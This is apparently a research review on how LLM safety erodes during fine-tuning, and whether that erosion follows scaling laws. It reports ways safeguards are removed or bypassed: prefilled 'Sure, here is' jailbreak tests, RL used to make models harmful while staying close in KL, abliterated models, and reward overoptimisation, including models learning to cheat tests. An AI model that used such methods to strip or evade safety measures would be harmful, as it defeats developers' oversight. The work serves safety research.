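The dispute matters in practice because several defences try to stop fine-tuning from moving the weights along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that these defences fail unless they track the directions as they change, but their theorems do not prove this. If a defence removes the component $Pg$ from every update, then $P(\theta-\theta^*)$ stays at zero throughout training, however strongly the fine-tuning loss curves. The defence can still fail if the sensitive directions themselves change. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a related fixed projection, which makes the trained adapter produce zero output for a chosen set of harmful inputs. The output for those inputs stays at zero however the adapter changes, but requests unlike them may get through.

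Evidence on whether the geometry changes is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that the largest safety curvature in part of Llama's final layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, whichever fine-tuning method is used. Both findings could be right, because the first is about curvature for refusals and the second is about the loss landscape for harmful content. If Guo and colleagues' result is typical, $\lambda$ is not constant, and the same movement reduces safety more late in a run than early on.

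### Anchoring to the starting model

Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons why their objectives separated late, and describe them as hypotheses. One is that some objectives hold the model near its starting point. A penalty on distance from the start has no effect on the first step, when the distance is zero, and pulls harder as the model moves away. Suppose the task pushes a weight $x$ at a constant rate of 1, and an anchor pulls it back in proportion to its distance:

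$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - \mu x, \qquad x(t) = \frac{1-e^{-\mu t}}{\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the anchored weight has moved 0.95 by $t = 1$, compared with 1 for a free weight. By $t = 10$ it has moved 6.3, compared with 10. The two runs start out almost identical and then separate, even though neither bends towards special directions.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a related limit. If the weights stay within a distance $r$ of the aligned model, the safety loss grows by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is the steepest rate at which it can change in that region. This limit does not depend on the length of the run, so an anchored model can stop losing safety while a free one continues. In their experiments, the anchor also restricted learning more than mixing in safety data did. (They used ordinary instructions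 as a stand-in for safety data, so they did not test refusals.)

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the best empirical support for anchoring. They found that when reinforcement learning and SFT performed equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved older abilities better and ended closer to the starting model in KL divergence. Their result concerns general abilities, not refusals.

Anchoring only partly explains the six-objective experiment. It fits the absence of persona drift under KL regularisation (although the penalty was very weak), but not that method's high average ASR on GSM8K. Vennemeyer and colleagues also suggest that the supervised term in ORPO acts as an anchor, which DPO lacks. But SFT uses only that term, and it produced the most persona drift. If the supervised term does help, it must do so in combination with the contrast between responses.

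### Accumulating safety data

The unsafe responses in the preference pairs may have protected ORPO, and a longer run contains more of them. Since the objectives tied in short runs, this explanation seems to require that a few safety examples have little effect. But Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples reduced the ASR to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. Their safety examples were explicit refusals, which probably work better than rejected responses in a preference pair.

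The early tie may have occurred because short runs did little damage, leaving even effective safety examples with little to prevent. Their benefit would become visible only as SFT made the model less safe. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a reason why occasional safety examples could have a large effect in the middle of a run. After further training had weakened a model's alignment, the model regained it much faster than it had first learned it.

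DPO is still the main problem for this explanation. It trains on the same kind of pairs, but its ASR rose almost as steeply as SFT's.

### Learning more of the task

An objective may also look safer because it teaches the task more slowly. If safety depends on how much a model has learned, a slower objective has not moved the model as far along the same curve. Consistent with this, *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* found that many methods for stabilising training mainly change how fast a model moves along a shared curve of task loss and general ability.

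This explanation fits the persona results surprisingly well. The two objectives with no significant drift, ORPO and KL regularisation, also tended to gain less capability. Models trained with inoculation prompting learned the task about as well as SFT models and drifted similarly. Safety data could not explain the persona results, so they had looked like the clearest effect of the objective, but slower learning might explain them.

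The jailbreak results fit a single shared curve less well, because models on such a curve would be equally safe if they were equally accurate. With the largest budget on GSM8K, inoculation prompting solved far more problems than ORPO at almost the same attack success rate (ASR). Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that ASR rose more steeply with accuracy under SFT and DPO than under ORPO and inoculation prompting.

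Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of how far training has gone. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, models had usually learned almost all of the task before they became misaligned, so their behaviour changed a lot while their accuracy changed by only a few more points. A better comparison would match models on task loss, which can keep falling after accuracy levels off. If ORPO and SFT models with the same task loss gave the same answers on the persona questionnaire, slower learning would explain the difference in drift. If the SFT models still drifted more, the objective would have an effect apart from learning speed.

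## Can safety loss be fitted by a scaling law?

If safety loss followed a known formula, a team could measure it in a few short runs and predict the loss in a long one. Developers already make such predictions about capability. For example, OpenAI used results from smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance with 1,000 times the compute, as Kalajdzievski (2024) notes in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable formula for safety loss and tested it on unseen runs. The best-established fits describe reward and general forgetting, and they do not reliably cover the start of training, where the theory of Springer and colleagues predicts that safety loss grows slowly.

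### What a fit must predict

A scaling law describes how one quantity changes with another over a wide range. The simplest version for attack success rate (ASR) would be a power law with an offset:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(x) = \mathrm{ASR}_0 + c\,x^p.$$

Here $x$ is the training budget, $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ is the attack success rate before training, and $c$ scales the rise. The exponent $p$ determines how quickly the rise grows with the budget, so doubling the budget multiplies the rise by $2^p$.

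To fit the law, a researcher chooses the values of $c$ and $p$ that bring the curve closest to the measurements. Papers usually report the quality of the fit as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the curve reproduces. A high $R^2$ is weak evidence by itself, because many different curves can pass close to a few points. A stronger test is to fix the formula and then use it to predict new runs, ideally with larger budgets than any run in the fit.

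### Safety fits from 2025 and 2026

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a formula for attack success rate (ASR), harmfulness or refusal as a function of steps, tokens or KL divergence, along with the range where it holds, its error and a test on held-out runs. The fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues is a theoretical lower bound near the starting point, not a curve fitted to data.

The closest attempt in spirit is *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, in which Canale (2026) also says that alignment has no law comparable to those for capability. Canale measured the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target and modelled it as $aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is model size. In data on small Pythia classifiers, the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute.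 For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The results for sycophancy were inconclusive.

Canale preregistered both analyses, which makes it harder to pick a favorable formula afterwards. But they concern how repair effort grows with model size, so a team cannot use them to predict how much safety a model will lose in a run of a given length.

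One of Canale's theorems does carry over to training budgets. If a quantity is a sum of several power laws, its apparent exponent rises with scale, because the fastest-growing term gradually takes over. Suppose the safety loss is

$$S = t^2 + 0.01\,t^4,$$

which would combine direct overlap with the sensitive directions and a path that bends towards them. Near $t = 1$, the apparent exponent is 2.02, and the second term is almost invisible. A power law fitted there would predict a loss of about 430 at $t = 20$, but the actual loss would be 2,000.

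#### KL divergence and training loss as the horizontal axis

Other recent papers plot safety against variables besides training length. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) took six fine-tuned versions of one model, three trained towards secure behaviour and three towards failure, and scaled each version's change in weights up or down. The six failure-rate curves differed when plotted against the scaling factor, but roughly lined up when plotted against KL divergence, across failure rates that varied by a factor of about 10,000. This suggests that KL captures something the six versions have in common, but they all started from the same base model, and the curves came from scaling finished models, not from training them for longer.

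Evidence on benign data is consistent with this. In *DataShield* (2026), models fine-tuned on the benign examples with the lowest risk to safety stayed very close in KL to the original model on harmful requests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), emergent misalignment rose logarithmically in most cases as training loss fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. If this holds more widely, a team might predict misalignment from how well a model has learned its task. However, in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then stopped changing, which leaves only a narrow range of loss values to fit.

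KL divergence from the original model cannot by itself predict safety loss across all training methods, because two methods can do different amounts of harm at the same KL. *HarmRLVR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models harmful and compared the result with SFT on harmful examples. The reinforcement-learning model stayed closer to the original but was more harmful, so a curve fitted to the SFT models would have seriously underestimated its harmfulness.

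### Reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-tested law of this kind. It shows that as training optimizes harder against an imperfect reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality of the responses eventually falls.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, because human ratings would have cost too much. It trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons between responses that the large model had labelled. The paper then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the responses with the large one.

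They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks its favourite. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reward peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and returns to zero when $d$ is 12.2.

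Gao and colleagues also tested whether the best-of-$n$ formula extrapolates. They chose it after seeing data for $n$ up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), then checked it with $n$ up to 60,000 (a KL of about 10). No one seems to have published a comparable test of a formula fitted to ASR.

Their results also contain a clear case of two choices that separate late. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for reward models of every size, so only $\beta$ differed. The gap in true reward between two reward models is then

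$$(\beta_2 - \beta_1)\,d \ln d.$$

If the two values of $\beta$ are 0.3 and 0.4, the gap is 0.14 at $d = 2$ and 1.7 at $d = 8$. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. Starting from $d = 2$, four times as many steps would therefore widen the gap about twelvefold. Short runs would also give a poor estimate of $\beta$, because $\beta$ has little effect until the model has moved some distance from its starting point.

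The law has limits that matter for safety. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds there. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar gain, so they advise against using KL to compare methods. Their reward measures the general quality of responses, which can fall without any change in how often a model refuses harmful requests.

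#### DPO and the amount of preference data

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related objectives, IPO and SLiC, and tested each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than the dataset's reference summaries.

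The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't settle which formula is right, and the two would diverge if extrapolated far enough.

For a study of budgets, the more useful result is that most of the loosely restrained runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, so the objective affected how far the win rate fell in longer runs. The largest model also declined less than the smallest.

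Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

This agrees with the early rise in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and gives the point at which the rise should stop. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL, because $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

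The tests of the dependence on $M$ used 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ gave an $R^2$ of 0.992 and $\ln M$ gave 0.990, so even a 500-fold range of data barely distinguished the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ itself fitted much worse, at 0.571. These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and the paper leaves tests with actual policy training to future work.

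### Forgetting over the first few hundred steps

Kalajdzievski fitted a law directly to training steps, but for general forgetting rather than safety. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on either OpenOrca instructions or recent news articles, and measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's on Wikipedia text, which rises as the predictions diverge.

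Let $P$ be the number of trained parameters and $N$ the number of steps. The fitted law for forgetting has the form

$$F(P,N) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}.$$

The bracket shrinks as either $P$ or $N$ grows, so forgetting rises towards the ceiling $s$. For OpenOrca, the values are approximately $a$ = 388,000, $b$ = 23.6, $\alpha$ = 0.035, $\beta$ = 0.147, $\rho$ = 7.69, $c$ = 0.0035 and $s$ = 0.99. With a LoRA rank of 8, or about 20 million trained parameters, these values give forgetting of about 0.71 after 50 steps, 0.80 after 100 and 0.86 after 200. The first doubling of steps adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.06.

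The law therefore flattens with training, while a fourth-power law steepens. The two do not necessarily conflict, because Kalajdzievski excluded the first 50 steps as a warm-up, and a slow start would appear there. At 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step, those 50 steps cover about 819,000 tokens, slightly more than the longest run in the six-objective experiment of Vennemeyer and colleagues. Because the law was fitted only to later steps, it cannot show how safety changes during the first 50.

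The law fit closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.960 for OpenOrca and 0.977 for news. But a high $R^2$ is easier to reach here because the law has seven constants and neighbouring points on a smooth training curve are nearly the same measurement. Stronger evidence comes from other methods. Without refitting, the law predicted forgetting under full fine-tuning, much larger LoRA ranks and several other schemes with an $R^2$ of 0.871. None of these runs tested longer training, since the main experiments stopped at 260 steps.

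Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting rose linearly as fine-tuning loss fell. For OpenOrca, each 0.1 drop in loss added about 0.17 to forgetting. This supports the idea that models forget more simply because they learn more of the task. But on the other training methods, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.185, and it underestimated forgetting when only the top three layers were trained. This suggests that forgetting depends on how a model learns as well as how much it learns.

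Kalajdzievski checked safety only briefly and by hand, giving three models 50 harmful requests with the reply already begun in the style of "Sure, here is". The original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. On science questions, however, the news model had deteriorated more than the OpenOrca model. The gap of eight refusals between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance, but there is no reason to assume that safety follows the curve for Wikipedia text.

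Later work has extended the law but has not closed this gap. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) studied finetuning all the weights with some pretraining data mixed in, and left LoRA to future work. Shenfeld and colleagues replaced training steps with KL divergence measured on the new task, which lets a team estimate forgetting without the old data. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) proposes using the constants of forgetting laws as warning signs of fragile alignment, but only as a direction for future research.

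### Why alignment may be easy to undo

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a different kind of law. It argues that a model is "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull it back towards its pretraining, because it was trained on far more pretraining data than alignment data.

Ji and colleagues measure this with compression. A model that gives a text a probability of $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a text with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the encoded length divided by the original length, and it falls as the model predicts the text better. Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so the researchers compare $\gamma$ with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of possible responses in a simplified version of the dataset. If all $M$ responses were equally likely, $\log M$ would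 be the encoded length needed to identify one.

The paper defines the normalised rate as $\log M - \gamma$, which rises as compression improves. But it also describes smaller values as better, and in its main theorem the rate rises as fine-tuning does damage. The sign in the definition is probably reversed.

For the theorem, let $n_1$ be the amount of pretraining data, $n_2$ the much smaller amount of alignment data and $n_3$ the still smaller amount of new fine-tuning data. As $n_3$ grows, the normalised rates change in the ratio

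$$\frac{\text{change for alignment data}}{\text{change for pretraining data}} \approx \frac{n_1}{n_2},$$

up to a constant factor. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would change roughly 1,000 times as much.

A simpler argument shows where such a ratio can come from. Suppose a model has minimised its total loss on both datasets, $n_1L_1 + n_2L_2$. At the minimum, a small change to the model leaves the total almost the same:

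$$n_1\,\Delta L_1 + n_2\,\Delta L_2 \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -\frac{n_1}{n_2}\,\Delta L_1.$$

The change per example is much larger in the small dataset, because fewer examples have to balance the change in the large one. In this version, the model gets much worse at alignment data while getting slightly better at pretraining text, whereas in the theorem of Ji and colleagues it gets worse at both. The theorem relies on further assumptions about how the data are distributed and treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. Real models train on them in sequence, which gives the latest data more influence.

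The experiments support the general idea. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first but lost safety faster during the unsafe training, and the decline then slowed. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones initially lost safety faster. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that larger models lost less safety in maths training, so the effect of size may depend on whether the new data are harmful.

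None of this gives a scaling law for ASR. The theorem compares how a small disturbance affects the model's fit to two datasets, but it does not predict how many steps the change takes or how many harmful requests the model would answer afterwards. A model can predict its alignment data noticeably worse and still refuse every harmful request. The paper leaves the link between elasticity and scaling laws to future work, including how much training data is needed for elasticity to appear.

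### Telling three exponents apart

Short runs contain little information about the exponent. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's ASR by 8 percentage points after 800,000 tokens. The table shows what the rise would have been at smaller budgets if it followed a power law with an exponent of 1, 2 or 4.

| Budget (tokens) | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
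| 400,000 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

*Invented data, in percentage points.*

Suppose each measured rise has a margin of error of 1.5 points. At 100,000 tokens, the predictions differ by at most one point, so the measurement can't distinguish between the exponents. At 200,000 tokens, the predictions for exponents of 1 and 4 differ by about two points, so the measurement can distinguish those two, but it can't distinguish an exponent of 2 from either.

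The run at 400,000 tokens is the most informative of the shorter ones. It clearly separates exponents of 1 and 4, but only just separates 1 from 2. The predictions for 1 and 2 differ by two points, and the margin of error on that comparison is about 1.7 points because the measurement at 800,000 tokens is uncertain too. The predictions for 2 and 4 differ by 1.5 points, which is within the error.

Distinguishing an exponent of 2 from an exponent of 4 at 200,000 tokens would require a margin of error below about 0.47 points, and therefore at least ten times as many harmful requests. The extra requests would not reduce variation between training runs. A longer run would distinguish the three laws more easily, since at 1.6 million tokens they predict rises of 16, 32 and 128 points.

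### Bounded scores

A rise of 128 points is impossible, because an ASR cannot exceed 100%. A power law can therefore describe only the early part of the curve, and its apparent exponent shrinks as the score approaches its ceiling. To see by how much, suppose the odds of a harmful answer, $\mathrm{ASR}/(1-\mathrm{ASR})$, grow exactly as $x^p$. The apparent exponent of the ASR itself is then

$$p\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

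With $p = 2$, a researcher would measure an exponent of 1.9 at an ASR of 5%, 1.0 at 50% and 0.2 at 90%, even though the underlying growth had not changed.

Real data show the same flattening. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), Llama 3 8B trained on 1,000 examples, most of them maths problems, with a varying number of harmful ones mixed in. The harmful score was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 with 100, 57.3 with 300 and 71.3 with 500. Measured from the starting score, the rise has an apparent exponent of 1.2 between 100 and 300 examples and 0.4 between 300 and 500. Treating the scores as percentages and using the odds gives 1.8 and 1.2, which is steadier but still not constant. (The total number of examples stayed the same, so this is a curve in harmful data, not in training length.)

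The starting score can distort the exponent as well. Suppose the ASR begins at 6% and rises in a straight line to 10% at 400,000 tokens and 14% at 800,000. The rise above 6% is proportional to the budget, so its exponent is 1. But fitting a power law to the ASR without subtracting the initial 6% gives an exponent of 0.49, because doubling the budget multiplies the total ASR by only 1.4.

The mix of requests also matters because an ASR is an average over requests that fail at different points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that, with repeated jailbreak attempts, a power law in the number of attempts appears only if the test includes enough requests that almost never succeed. Llama 3 8B had no such requests within the sampling limit, and its failures disappeared faster than any power law. A fit of ASR to training length could likewise change with the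 benchmark, even for the same model and run.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by fitting the log-odds of a harmful answer, or by fitting a sigmoid curve, already used for reinforcement learning, which levels off at a ceiling. But measurements taken before the sigmoid starts to level off give almost no information about where the ceiling is. Recording the probability the model assigns to a refusal would help even more, because that probability can fall well before any answer changes.

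## Do rankings reverse with longer runs, larger models or reinforcement learning?

The method that does best in a small comparison can fall behind after more training, on a larger model or once reinforcement learning follows. The clear examples all concern capability, mostly in maths. For safety, the closest case is the possible crossover between SFT and ORPO on harmful data. In the one safety comparison across model sizes, the same method won at every size, but its lead was tiny on the smallest model and large on the biggest. In reinforcement learning, the wording of a prompt can greatly affect safety, but only after the model has learned to cheat on its tests.

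### Dividing a data budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on up to 20,000 examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. SFT received all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples. They tested summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths, but not safety.

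Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, the best split included more preference data, often three preference pairs for every SFT example. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. A team that ran its pilot on 500 examples would therefore pick SFT alone, and could waste much of its data if it kept that choice for 20,000 examples.

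Preference data could not replace SFT completely. On maths, giving SFT less than a tenth of the budget improved results by 15–20% compared with giving it nothing. Before this training, the models often answered maths problems with just a number, and DPO discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. A small amount of SFT before DPO taught the models to write out their steps.

This reversal appears when budget is measured in examples, but it may not hold when budget is measured in tokens, because each preference pair contains two responses. Larger budgets also added both new examples and more training steps, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

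### High SFT scores that mislead

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and different teams may handle the two stages. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model with the best maths score after SFT still scores best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and averaged each model's accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

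A higher score after SFT often did not lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs on the same SFT data gave a higher score than two, but a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning. Mistral NeMo 12B kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its final score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Qwen3 4B scored far higher after SFT than before it, but its final score fell with more SFT. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones, but the final model was significantly worse.

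Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples from the SFT dataset, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training data. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 responses to a problem is correct. If a model answers a problem $n$ times and $c$ of the answers are correct, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

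With 4 correct answers out of 256, Pass@1 is only 1.6%, but Pass@64 is 69%.

Pass@64 helps because reinforcement learning needs a correct response to reinforce. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. Reinforcement learning can make the second model more reliable on every problem, but the first has no correct responses to learn from on the half it never solves.

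The table shows how well each measure predicted the final ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure put the models in exactly the right order.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
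| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The held-out loss is not comparable across SFT datasets, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. The final scores are somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues took the best result from at least four reinforcement-learning runs and several checkpoints.

Even the ordinary SFT score was a decent guide to results after reinforcement learning, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. It failed mainly when a recipe improved the score through repetition or easy examples. A team could try something like Pass@64 for safety by sampling 64 responses to each harmful request, which would reveal harmful answers too rare for an ordinary test to catch. Whether this would predict safety after reinforcement learning is less clear, because maths training rewards correct answers and does not directly encourage rare harmful answers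 to become common.

### Final level and speed in reinforcement learning

Rankings can also reverse within a single reinforcement-learning run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. After roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the pass rate followed a sigmoid curve:

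$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, because the denominator is then 2. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A design choice can therefore change the final level, $A$, or only how fast training reaches it, which depends on $B$ and $C_{mid}$. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with higher numerical precision, $A$ rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer responses also raised $A$. How they averaged the loss over responses and normalised rewards mainly affected speed.

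The same choice can affect the ceiling in one recipe and only the speed in another. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings, returning to the lower precision hardly changed the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model, but the higher precision still helped a larger model. They also say that the selection of training problems mainly affects speed, although in their own test, dropping problems that had become too easy raised the ceiling.

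#### Two curves that cross

Khatri and colleagues give fitted values for two versions of their recipe with different maximum response lengths. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, $A$ is 0.610, $B$ is 1.92 and $C_{mid}$ is 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the values are 0.645, 1.89 and 11,272 GPU-hours. The table shows both curves, assuming each model starts with a pass rate of 30%.

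| GPU-hours | Pass rate, shorter responses | Pass rate, longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 34.3% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 41.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| 64,000 | 60.9% | 63.3% |

The curves cross at about 34,500 GPU-hours. They would cross at about 40,000 if the starting pass rate were 20%, and at about 28,000 if it were 40%.

Many of the early comparisons in this project stopped at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At that point, the run that eventually scores higher is still more than 17 points behind, although the reversal is partly predictable from the slopes. Between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, the run with shorter responses gains about 2 points and the run with longer ones gains 11.

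A fitted curve can predict a crossing, but only from a fairly long run. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted a curve to the first half of a run and checked it against the second. In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 predicted a ceiling of 0.645, close to the level the run reached. A power law fitted to the same points predicted 1.0, a perfect score. A team would need runs of about 17,000 GPU-hours to predict the crossing in the table with the same margin.

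*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a similar limit. Most reinforcement-learning runs end before the levelling-off, so the paper also fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Predictions up to twice the compute were very reliable in maths but varied more in coding and planning.

The test set matters too. With small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems from the training dataset kept improving, while results on other benchmarks stopped rising early. Safety tests usually resemble the training data even less, so a good fit to the training reward would not be enough to predict safety.

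For safety, it is still useful to distinguish an objective that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) a long run eventually reaches from one that only delays the rise. ORPO's early accuracy deficit might likewise reflect lower final accuracy or only slower learning at first.

### Larger models

The ranking of training methods can change with a larger model, even if the recipe stays the same. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K maths problems. One method was SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen starting model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

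| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of the three trained methods on the smaller model and the best on the larger one, which Li calls a complete inversion.

Formatting explains much of the reversal. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. A more lenient rule, which also looks for the answer elsewhere in the response, raises SFT's score on the 7B model by 3.9 points and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, presumably because it sometimes picks out the wrong number. SimPO then scores 80.9% and SFT 80.3%, which is a tie. On the 1.5B model the two rules differ by less than 1.4 points, so formatting doesn't explain SimPO's deficit there. The safest conclusion is that SimPO caught up on the larger model and learned to format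 its answers better.

Li used LoRA for the 7B model and trained all the weights of the smaller ones. This probably didn't cause the reversal, because LoRA made little difference on a 3B model. But all the models come from one family, and no one has checked whether the reversal still occurs when all the weights of the 7B model are trained.

Li also found a fault that could affect other comparisons. The software presented the data in the same order in every run, so most methods at first gave identical results with different random seeds. A team with this fault could repeat a run and wrongly conclude that training has no randomness. With the fault fixed, two DPO runs on the 3B model scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

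### A safety gap that widens with model size

The most direct evidence on model size and safety comes from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with "abliterated" models, which other developers had modified to stop them refusing, and taught them to refuse again using preference pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

They compared standard DPO, which takes the preference pairs in random order, with a curriculum that goes from easy pairs to hard ones. A pair is easy if the model's own response to the prompt is already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. The curriculum has three stages, and after each stage the current model replaces the frozen reference model in the DPO loss. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, about 1,400 as estimated from the size of the dataset.

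The table shows how far the curriculum reduced harmful responses compared with standard DPO, in percentage points.

| Qwen3 model | Reduction, direct requests | Reduction, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.6 | 5 |
| 4B | 13 | 26–27 |
| 8B | 29 | 26–27 |

The curriculum beat standard DPO at every model size, but the gap on direct requests was only 1.6 points at 1.7B. A team that tested only that model might have kept standard DPO because it is simpler. The gap widened on the larger models because standard DPO became less effective. With the curriculum, the harmful response rate stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes.

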